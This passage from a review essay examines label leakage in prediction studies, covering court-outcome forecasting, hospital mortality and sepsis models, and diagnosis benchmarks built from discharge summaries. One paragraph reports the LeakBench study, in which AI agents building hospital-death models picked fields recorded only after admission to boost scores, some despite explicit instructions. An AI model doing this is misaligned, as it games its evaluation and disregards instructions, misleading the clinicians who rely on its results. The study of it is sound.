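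The facts sections were slightly longer than the communicated cases, at about 2,000 words versus 1,800, which might have helped the SVM. Medvedeva and colleagues therefore cut material from the middle of each facts section until the two were about the same length. The SVM then scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 on the full sections. The researchers conclude that the ruling affects how the court writes the facts. The control rules out length as the explanation, but it cannot separate the influence of the ruling from that of new information, because a shortened facts section still contains things the court learned after it communicated the case.

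The features that the SVM relied on are another clue. Its 100 strongest word sequences averaged 2.5 words on judgments and 1.4 on the early documents, where many were single words or common pairs such as "public prosecutor". The longer sequences could be stock phrases that the court uses for one outcome or the other, but similar events in similar cases could also produce them.

In 2020 the gap disappeared, as scores on the early documents fell slightly and scores on judgments fell sharply. Given the judgments, the models still recognised at least 90% of non-violations, but only 38–46% of violations, down from 68–93% the year before. No model, on either input, matched the 67% accuracy of always answering "violation".

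Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause and found none. The length of the texts, the vocabulary, the mix of countries and the format of the judgments had not changed. The court had decided only 4% fewer cases than in 2019, and the events behind them were too old to involve Covid-19. The early documents for the same cases were nearly as informative as usual, so the cases themselves had probably not become much harder. Something about the judgments no longer matched what the models had learned. The researchers treat the year as an anomaly, which is reasonable after four consistent years, but nobody could have predicted it from the earlier scores.

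### Hearing only the applicant

Medvedeva and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation, that part of the score gap reflects later evidence. A communicated case summarises the applicant's complaint and may be subjective and incomplete. The court then hears from the government and investigates, so the judgment contains a fuller account.

In support, they note that the models forecast violations better than non-violations from the early documents, whereas the two scores were closer on judgments. A one-sided account should make weak complaints look strong, but the test sets also contained more violations than non-violations, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class even when a model identifies both equally well. In 2019, H-BERT correctly identified 67% of the non-violations from the early documents and 63% of the violations, so it did not favour the applicant. Its F1 was still lower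 for non-violations (0.61 against 0.67). The SVM did favour the applicant, correctly identifying 77% of violations and only 53% of non-violations.

Aletras and colleagues defended using judgments on the grounds that the parties rarely dispute the facts and the court mostly takes them from national rulings. If so, the government's reply should add little to the facts, and most of the gap would have to come from selection and wording. If the reply changes the facts a lot, a judgment is a poor stand-in for an application. Either way, the 79% accuracy reported in 2016 is not a guide to how well a model would do with an application.

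A direct test would give the models the government's observations along with the communicated case, since the court receives both before it rules. If the scores rose to nearly 0.9, later evidence would explain most of the gap. The researchers' dataset does not include those observations, so how much of the gap comes from later evidence remains unknown.

The communicated cases may make forecasting look easier than it is for most users, because the court writes them in a uniform style and its questions often show how it classifies the complaint legally. Applicants do not have these documents when they apply. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasting from other early documents to be harder.

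### Complaints, briefs and lower-court rulings

Medvedeva and McBride found data suitable for forecasting in 12 papers, only seven of which used text. Their review lists the following results for models that used a document written before the ruling.

| Starting document | Result |
|---|---|
| Communicated cases, European Court of Human Rights | 75% accuracy in one study, 65–68% in a later one |
| Plaintiffs' claims in US class actions | 67% accuracy |
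| Complaints in US civil cases | 61% accuracy |
| Legal briefs in US cases | MCC 0.48 |
| Lower-court rulings, German tax appeals | F1 0.57 |
| Lower-court rulings, Brazilian federal appeals | MCC 0.37 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. If two outcomes were equally common and the errors fell evenly on both, an MCC of 0.48 would mean 74% accuracy and 0.37 about 69%. The table doesn't rank the types of document, because the studies differ in court, outcome and measure, but its scores are well below the 90% or more that papers using judgments often report.

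Complaints and briefs usually give one party's version of the facts. Lower-court rulings give the version of a judge who does not decide the appeal, and they are written before the appeal begins. However, not everyone who could appeal does, so a model trained on appeals learns from a selected group of cases. Many countries also publish only some of their rulings at each court level.

In a study that Medvedeva and colleagues describe, Branting and others predicted whether a bar association would investigate or close a complaint about a US lawyer's conduct. From the text of the complaint, the best model reached a weighted F1 of 0.52. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised the score to 0.55. The score reached 0.70 only with the allegation codes that intake staff assign after reading the complaint. An office that sorts its caseload after intake can fairly use those codes, but they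 do not exist yet when a client is deciding whether to complain.

A model can also make predictions from the court file as it grows. Lera and colleagues collected 835,190 filings and court orders from their American lawsuits, about eight per case, from state and federal courts in 12 states. A large language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document. Their model had to distinguish three outcomes, so its 61% accuracy is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. A "loss" includes dismissals on procedural grounds, so it does not always mean that a court weighed the evidence.

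Collections like this are rare, but judgments are easy to get. Chinese courts, which publish millions of decisions, supplied the data for 78 of the 171 papers in the 2023 review, and the European Court of Human Rights for at least 27. Medvedeva and McBride argue that benchmarks made from the facts in judgments are of little or no help in forecasting, but researchers keep making them. For example, Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah built an Arabic dataset from the judgments of Saudi commercial courts for *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* (2025).

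Models that use structured data instead of running text can also depend on information from the decision. One model of construction disputes used the value of the claim. Medvedeva and McBride could not tell whether this was the sum the claimant had asked for or the sum established during the proceedings, and only the first would be available in time to make a prediction. Another system predicts rulings on the right to a fair trial from a user's answers to questions about the case. Only a judge can settle some of these questions with authority, so the user has to supply part of the decision to get a prediction.

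The mismatch can affect the public. The academic website ADELE predicts outcomes in Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes from claims that people type in, but its developers neither trained nor tested it on claims written by users.

### Findings of fact in workers' compensation cases

Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, tested models on disputes before the North Carolina Industrial Commission, the state body that decides whether injured workers get benefits. They took the position of an insurance analyst who wants to know whether denying a certain type of claim is prudent and must decide before any dispute has started.

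The commission's decisions have separate sections for the issues to be heard, the findings of fact and the award. The researchers gave the models either the issues or the findings, and took the outcome from the award. They reason that workers know the issues before they contact a lawyer. They concede that the findings usually come from testimony at the hearing, but write that "for this study, we assume findings of fact also exist beforehand".

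Their own sample of the data contradicts this. It is a finding that a doctor had judged the nodules on a worker's hands to be unrelated to the accident, and had confirmed this in a deposition, which is testimony under oath taken outside the hearing. Nobody could have written that when the insurer was deciding whether to deny the claim.

They tested eight large language models that were not trained on such cases and eleven combinations of older methods that were. The table gives their accuracy.

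| Model | Issues only | Findings of fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.3% | 75.6% |
| Average of eight language models | 51.0% | 83.7% |
| Word frequencies with a random forest | 69.3% | 76.4% |
| BERT classifier | 68.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of eleven older methods | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| Always answering "the worker wins" | 63.2% | 64.5% |

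Given only the issues, the language models did worse than a program that always answered that the worker wins. They had little information and mostly answered that the worker had lost. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised 98% of the losses but, judging from its published scores, only about 4% of the wins. When given the findings, the language models gained 33 points on average.

The older methods gained less than 5 points on average, a difference Manathunga and Doan describe as little. The difference was larger by AUROC, which averaged 0.69 on issues and 0.79 on findings. The AUROC values for the language models come from bare yes-or-no answers, so they are not comparable with these. The older methods may have been unable to use much of what the findings revealed about the decision. The researchers removed digits, punctuation and common words from the text before training these methods. Standard lists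 of common words often include "not", and without it "related to the accident" and "not related to the accident" look the same. A large language model can follow the sentence in which the commission accepts a doctor's opinion. Manathunga and Doan remark that a reader of the findings may sense what the decision will be.

The 33-point gain compares models tested on different sets of cases, since only 6,103 records had text in the issues section, while 14,225 had findings. Workers won about equally often in both sets, so the difference in cases probably doesn't explain most of the gain. At least 4,922 of the 15,406 original records must have had both sections, so the researchers could have run both tests on those.

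Even that would not have isolated the leakage, because a list of issues contains very little information, and an insurer deciding on a claim also has an accident report and medical records. A model given those might do much better than 51%. Manathunga and Doan suggest that claims staff could use language models early on, with factual summaries or incident reports, but they did not test the models on such documents.

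### Starting from the evidence

Liu, Tong and colleagues (*Legal Fact Prediction*, 2024) accept the objection to judge-written facts and start from what the parties bring to court. Their dataset covers 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types. For each case, it includes the plaintiff's claims, both sides' evidence, the judge's findings of fact and the ruling on each claim. The model must predict whether the court upheld a claim fully, partly or not at all.

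The researchers compared three ways of predicting the ruling. The model worked directly from the evidence, from the judge's facts, or from its own prediction of which facts the judge would find. The four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% accuracy from the evidence alone, 48.2% with predicted facts and 50.5% with the judge's facts. Always answering "fully upheld" would have been right 38.7% of the time. Two models specialised in law did little better than guessing with any of the inputs. Using the evidence instead of the judge's facts lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, which the researchers report as a relative loss of 7.42%.

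The 3.7-point difference is far smaller than the gaps in Strasbourg, but it compares two parts of a judgment, both written after the decision. Legal experts first discarded judgments that described the evidence too vaguely, and Liu and colleagues then had a language model extract the evidence from the rest. A judge may describe the evidence in light of the ruling, which would raise the score from evidence. The judge's summary also omits details of the original documents, which would lower the score. The researchers list only the second effect among their limitations.

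The evidence lists preserve conflicts that a facts section removes. In one dispute over rent, the landlord submitted documents to prove that the tenant had not moved out by 7 July 2023, and the tenant submitted a chat record to prove that the shop had closed on 31 May. The list includes both versions, but the judge has accepted one of them by the time the facts are written. A model that works from the list has to weigh the conflicting evidence, as a lawyer would.

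The models did not weigh the evidence very well. For cases with evidence from both sides, the researchers changed the order of the list and ran the two-step method again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was about 50% with the plaintiff's evidence first and 40% with the defendant's first. Because the order of the list can change the score by ten points, a difference of 3.7 points between two kinds of input is weak evidence about either.

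Records of what the parties said in court would be a more direct source than the judge's summary. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) credits a 2021 study by Ma and others with moving beyond such summaries by representing a case through its stages. That study used records of the courtroom debate, which the public usually cannot obtain, according to Liu and colleagues. These records are fair input for predicting the outcome for a party deciding whether to settle between the hearing and the ruling, but they do not exist yet when someone is deciding whether to sue.

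Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, set out to predict appeals to the Supreme Court of India "without the benefit of hindsight", using only the information available when a case comes up for decision. But their input consists of sentences from the finished judgments, which a classifier sorted by role. The researchers first gave the models the facts alone, then added the statutes and precedents, the lower courts' rulings, and the parties' arguments in turn. The F1 of their best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was 0.695 with the facts alone and rose to 0.696, 0.717 and 0.737 with each addition.

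This is closer to a real appeal than giving a model the whole judgment, as earlier work on the same collection had done. But every input still comes from the judges who decided the appeal. Lawyers can look up any statute or precedent beforehand, but they don't know which ones the court will cite. The lower court's ruling predates the appeal, but the models received the Supreme Court's description of it. And if the classifier mistakes a line of the court's reasoning for a statement of fact, the model receives that line too.

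Nigam and colleagues did not test the models on documents from before the decision, so their study does not measure how much the scores would differ. The lower courts' original rulings would be the obvious documents to test first, since every appeal has one and the lawyers on both sides already have it.

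## Hospital records: diagnosis codes and notes completed after the event

A hospital record has many authors who write at different times and for different purposes, so some of it is available when a decision is made and some is written afterward. Doctors and nurses write notes on what they see and plan. They order tests and drugs, and the computer logs the time of each order. In many hospitals they also keep a list of the patient's current conditions, called a problem list. After the patient leaves, professional coders read the signed notes and assign diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. A researcher who downloads the finished record gets all of these entries together.

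Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, imagine a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later the patient has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record could have included only abdominal pain. The finished record has codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest, so a model that uses these codes to predict the death has the cardiac arrest as an input.

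### Two times for every fact

Entries with a time stamp can also mislead. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that stores both the time of each event and the time the information became available. In one example from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital, staff took a blood sample 40 hours after admission, and the thyroid result reached the record 8 hours later. If a researcher went by the sample time, a model making a forecast at hour 44 would receive a result that no doctor had seen yet. In the demonstration subset of MIMIC-IV, the information arrived after the event for 71% of timed entries.

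Yang and colleagues also measured how wrong dates affect a model that predicts a stand-in for death. They trained one model on patient histories in which the diagnoses were dated too early, and another on histories limited to what was available at the time. The first model reached an AUROC of 0.965 when the test histories had the same error, which is the score a study would report if it missed the error. On test histories without the error, the first model reached only 0.642, while the second reached 0.829. The leak therefore inflated the first model's test score and also made it predict much worse in use than the second model. The invented court model that learned to rely on "failed to establish" had the same problem.

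The diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV have no timestamps, so *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, left them out. While checking for other leaks, the researchers found that their own earlier version had given the model the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

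American hospitals also mark whether each coded condition was present on admission, but the mark doesn't reliably identify codes that are safe to use for prediction. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add the mark after they assign the code. In their example, a coder could fairly mark the appendicitis as present on admission because the patient had it on the first day, when the doctors knew only about the pain.

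### Deaths predicted from billing codes

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, test results or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, covering 2008 to 2019. Patients died in hospital in 8,417 of these admissions (2.0%). The researchers split the admissions by date, training on 70% and testing on 20%, with no patient in both sets.

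The three models, all standard methods, reached AUROCs of 0.976, 0.973 and 0.971. Ramadan and colleagues note that these scores are higher than those of published models that used many other parts of the record.

The reason is clear from the strongest codes. In the simplest model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by about 113 and an encounter for palliative care by about 98. The brain death figure is very uncertain (95% interval 13 to 948), but a doctor who has diagnosed brain death has little use for a prediction of death. A code for "do not resuscitate" status, which records a decision to withhold resuscitation, ranked first in one of the other two models and second in the other.

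A stranger code, for superficial injury to the cornea (a scratch on the eye), ranked 17th in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more likely to record minor conditions when a patient is fairly stable, so the code signals a low risk of death. They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that some patients came in because of the eye injury and had nothing worse. If they are right, the code is informative because of when staff choose to record it, and a researcher who searched the codes for words about dying would not find it.

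Part of the 0.976 comes from diagnoses already known at admission. A patient's diabetes is usually on file from earlier visits, and a broken leg is obvious on arrival. Ramadan and colleagues did not run the same models on only the codes known at admission, so they cannot say how much of the score would remain.

Ramadan and colleagues then checked how common the practice is. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, sorted the results by citations per year and read down the list until they had 100. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as input, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. The count does not show how much the codes raised the scores of those 37 studies. They suspect that the problem is at least as common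 in private hospital data, which other researchers can't inspect, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

Late information gets into prediction models partly through carelessness with documentation and partly because it raises the score. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that build models of hospital deaths and choose the input fields themselves. Without instructions about timing, agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose fields that hospitals fill in only later, such as length of stay, in all ten runs each. When the researchers told them to predict at the moment of admission, neither chose such fields in any of ten runs. A Claude model avoided them with or without the instruction, but two older models, tested a month earlier, still used them in nine and four of ten runs after the instruction. A simple search procedure without a language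 model also chose these fields because they improved its score.

Using information from after admission can greatly raise a model's measured accuracy. In an earlier analysis led by Bao, adding procedures, length of stay and in-hospital complications raised a death model's AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high when most of the patients a model ranks as most at risk do die. Even 0.242 may overstate the model's accuracy, because Bao and colleagues treat diagnoses marked as present on admission as fair input.

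### Notes from the last days of a stay

A nurse may write that the family has met the doctors and agreed to stop the ventilator. A model that predicts death from this note is using information recorded while the patient was alive, but its prediction gives the staff no new information. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, consider such language the strongest technical threat to studies that predict deterioration from old notes. They list mentions of comfort care, limits on treatment, family meetings, transfer arrangements and support for the bereaved. Even "patient comfortable" may describe end-of-life care.

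Notes from a whole stay make death in hospital look easy to predict. In *Unfolding physiological state* (2014), Ghassemi, Doshi-Velez and colleagues combined topics from the notes with structured data and reached an AUROC of 0.96 for death in hospital, but 0.82 for death within 30 days and 0.81 within a year. Later deaths are harder to predict in any case, and the staff had not yet started to write about them. Scores are more modest with early notes only. *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes* (2019) reports 0.836 from the first 12 hours of notes, 0.868 from 24 hours and 0.889 from 48.

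These studies used different models and patients. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath's *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison, although it uses coded events, such as drugs and test results, instead of text. They predicted hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of a stay and again from the whole stay, in MIMIC-IV and in eICU, another intensive-care database. They compared a neural network's internal representation, a more interpretable version of it made with a sparse autoencoder, and a simple count of events. The table gives the AUROCs.

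| Database | Method | First 48 hours | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Network's own representation | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| MIMIC-IV | Sparse autoencoder features | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV | Count of events | 0.864 | 0.945 |
| eICU | Network's own representation | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| eICU | Sparse autoencoder features | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| eICU | Count of events | 0.827 | 0.855 |

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the higher scores to entries near the end of the stay, such as comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment. The count leaves out the entry for the death itself, so its rise in MIMIC-IV must come from other entries. Some of those are legitimate later evidence, since a patient whose kidneys fail on day six is more likely to die. The table doesn't separate them from entries like comfort-care orders.

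Testing on whole stays can badly mislead someone choosing a method. The autoencoder features give nearly perfect predictions on whole stays and beat every other method in both databases, but they come last on the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV, behind a program that only counts events. Similarly, the neural networks that beat a simpler model on Strasbourg judgments lost their advantage on early documents.

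Martin-Loeches and Cai want researchers to report results with and without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. They admit that this is crude, because a dying patient's last day or two is when an early warning would be most useful. The cut also uses the outcome, because nobody at the bedside knows when the last 48 hours begin. A window that starts at admission, like the one Sainsbury and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

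Another remedy is to change the outcome that the model predicts. *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (2018) counts a note of "do not resuscitate" or "comfort measures only" as the outcome, along with death. The model uses data from the first 24 hours to predict outcomes from hour 36 onwards, and the researchers dropped patients who died or went home before hour 36. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, similarly suggests counting contact with palliative care as the outcome, so that the model has to anticipate the family's decision. In its example, a model that predicts death at the moment when staff disconnect the ventilator is detecting a decision that the family has already made.

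Notes can also reveal a planned discharge before it happens. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 patients who had planned spine surgery, of whom 438 went home the next day. They tried to predict these early discharges using only notes written on the day of surgery. The model still relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc", because surgeons had already written things like "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Masking the most influential of these words in the training notes did not consistently change the AUROC. The model's probabilities matched actual rates better, but it identified fewer of the early discharges.

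Whether this is leakage depends on the user. A manager finding beds for tomorrow could fairly use a surgeon's plan, which exists on the day, but the surgeon who wrote it would learn nothing from the forecast. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate legitimate planning from invalid cues. The way they cut the record may also create a second leak. For patients who stayed longer, they describe removing only notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would leave in notes written after the day of surgery if the stay lasted several days. Patients who went home the next day have no such notes.

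### Orders that reveal a suspicion

The clearest traces of treatment in a record are drugs for the condition the model is supposed to predict. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure within a year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, and patients taking them probably already had the condition without a recorded diagnosis. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues also built a model to predict which Covid-19 patients would go into intensive care. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when they removed mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after such an admission, from the inputs.

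Even an order that isn't for treatment can reveal what a doctor thinks. Doctors who suspect a heart attack order a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model can learn that patients with this order do worse, whatever the test result. A blood test ordered in the middle of the night also shows that someone was worried about the patient.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict hospital outcomes from basic patient and hospital details and the items charged on the first day, which show that a test took place but not what it found. They used 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. For death in hospital, the model reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full electronic record of the first 24 hours. The scores were 0.82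 and 0.86 for stays of a week or more, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models of this kind may be relying on clinicians' own judgments, and that a model has to beat these scores before anyone claims it can guide decisions. The comparison is loose because the published model was built on different patients at two hospitals. It also doesn't prove that the full-record model relies on orders, since two models can reach similar scores using different information. But in this comparison, test results, vital signs and notes together add at most 0.06 to the AUROC, which is a small gain.

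A model that relies on test orders can also do harm. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still assigns a high risk because the test was ordered, and the doctor may then look for a problem that isn't there.

### Sepsis warnings before treatment starts

Software that warns of sepsis offers the best opportunity to measure this effect, because hospital records show when treatment was ordered. The Epic sepsis model, made by a large supplier of hospital record systems, scores each patient's risk every 20 minutes. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested its first version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score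 up to each of three cut-off points. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

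In the last row the model does no better than chance, and its alerts are right about as often as alerts on random patients would be. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. The result in the first row is probably also too high because patients with sepsis stayed longer. Their median stay was 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so their highest scores came from about three times as many readings.

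Part of the drop between the second and third rows may be because the model had less data by the time of the first order. But the AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.61 before the first fluids, which suggests that the model relied more on signs that clinicians were looking for infection than on fluids. The model also used antibiotics as an input. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later evaluation at two county emergency departments, found that the median warning came 0 minutes before sepsis.

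Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the clinicians' first relevant order. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

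That looks like a model that no longer copies the doctors, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the new model's alerts were live during the study, so clinicians may have placed some of the orders in response to an alert, which would make the model appear to be ahead of them. Second, Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used, counts a patient as infected only if a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics. The label therefore depends on a clinician's suspicion, just as the reviewers' ratings of anaesthetic care depended on the injury.

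Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the first problem by running the revised model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Under the Sepsis-3 definition the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. This gives only limited reassurance, because their version of Sepsis-3 defines the onset of sepsis as the time of the culture or the antibiotics, so there were few later scores to remove. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, which is not part of the definition, the AUROC was 0.75.

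The order may not explain all of this last drop. The AUPRC rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, and because AUPRC depends on how common sepsis is, the two calculations probably cover different mixes of patients. An AUROC of 0.75 would still be far better than the original model's 0.47 in Michigan.

Predicting sepsis before its official onset time may also be too easy a target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before onset. The survey covered only patients who did have sepsis, and reading a description is easier than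 spotting the illness on a busy ward, so clinicians in practice would often start antibiotics later than the survey suggests.

### Notes that AI systems write

Some statements in a clinical note don't reflect anyone's judgment at the time stamped on it. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite an audit in which 93% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied text, and 58% of those contained errors. They add that a note a doctor signs in the late afternoon may describe an assessment from the morning. AI systems now also draft notes and summaries, which other AI systems read.

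In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens to an unfounded suspicion in such a chain. They took 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates AI-written notes. A language model reworded a passage in each record and, in a second copy, also added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, phrased as an open possibility. Another language model then read all the notes and wrote the hospital-course part of the discharge summary. Researchers also use discharge summaries to test AI diagnosis.

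The insertion caused diagnoses that commonly accompany the patient's main illness to appear in 24.6% of the summaries, and diagnoses that rarely do in 16.1%. With five other models as readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The usual measures of summary quality did not detectably change. The clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the insertions to be unsupported by the record. Seven of these reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

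In this experiment, the AI-written summaries almost always preserved the uncertainty about the added diagnosis, stating it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. That uncertainty can still be lost later, because under US coding rules for hospital stays, coders generally record a diagnosis that the final notes call "possible" or "probable" as if it were established. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci did not follow the records to the coding stage, but a possibility that no clinician ever raised could enter a billing database as an ordinary code, and a model trained on those codes could not distinguish it from a real diagnosis.

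## Diagnosis tests built from finished patient records

Testing whether a language model can diagnose illness requires patients whose diagnosis is certain. Hospital archives hold thousands of them, but the fullest account of each is usually the discharge summary, written by a doctor who already knew the diagnosis. Researchers therefore cut the summary off before the diagnosis, or have a language model rewrite it as the story of a patient who has just arrived. They then delete the name of the illness and ask the model being tested to supply it. Other researchers do the same with case reports from medical journals.

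### Turning a discharge summary into a test case

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, MIMIC-CDM, from the records of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers searched for patients by diagnosis code, then checked that the illness was listed first among the discharge diagnoses.

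The researchers took two parts of each discharge summary: the physical examination and the history of present illness, the doctor's account of how the symptoms began and developed. They dropped patients whose history already named the illness, most of whom had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. They kept the findings from the radiology reports but left out the conclusions, where the radiologist often gave the diagnosis. They replaced any remaining mention of the illness with three underscores.

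The remaining information still points to the diagnosis, often legitimately. In 791 of the 957 radiology reports for appendicitis (82.7%), the radiologist described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid, and a surgeon would normally have that report before operating. The laboratory results are harder to defend because the dataset includes the first result of every test from the whole stay, which can include tests that doctors ordered only after they had reached the diagnosis.

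The language models of the time did poorly anyway. Given all the information on 80 of these cases, German doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor got 92.5%. Models based on Llama 2, then Meta's leading open model, averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors.

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. They had converted 300,720 discharge summaries into tables that separate admission examinations from discharge examinations, so they could leave out the discharge findings, which might mention a healing appendectomy wound, for example. Every model they tried did at least as well as it had on the original text, with scores from 82.0% to 90.4%.

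This suggests that models can score well without the discharge findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leakage from those findings. The researchers changed the source of the text when they applied the filter, so a tidier layout could have raised the scores while the loss of cues lowered them. The history of present illness still came word for word from the discharge summary. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians choose what goes into a summary in retrospect and may leave out distracting observations, competing hypotheses and the uncertainty they felt during care.

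Test builders commonly show the model only the sections of the discharge summary that come before the answer. *Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA* (Ou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this "to avoid label leakage" in a set of 1,280 questions about diagnoses, drugs and instructions at discharge. But the doctor writes the whole summary at the end of the stay, so those earlier sections were also written after the decision.

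### The same patients in four versions

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much easier this makes the diagnosis in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They drew 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses, and left out injuries, mental illness, transfers and patients who seemed to have arrived with a diagnosis. For a matched comparison, they prepared four versions of the same case for each of 1,053 of these patients.

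The *discharge history* is the part of the discharge summary that precedes the physical examination. The *rewritten summary* imitates DiagGym, an existing benchmark. A language model writes it from the record, under DiagGym's instruction to describe only the time before the patient reached hospital and not to imply a diagnosis. A second check then discarded 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word.

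The *presentation-time record* is the closest the researchers could get to decision-time input. It contains the patient's sex and the notes from triage, the quick assessment on arrival. These notes include the chief complaint (the reason for the visit in a few words), vital signs, a pain score and a grade of urgency. The researchers added allergies, past illnesses and family history, which they had to take from the discharge summary. The last version contains only sex and chief complaint.

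Four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters read one version at a time and picked the most likely of the 50 groups. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words in each version, and tested six models as agents that could order up to eight examinations and see the real results.

| Version of the case | Four language models | The same, diagnosis terms deleted | Word-based classifier | Six agents with real test results |
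|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 55.1% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 48.1% | 37.9% |
| Presentation-time record | 25.4% | 21.4% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 35.0% | not tested |

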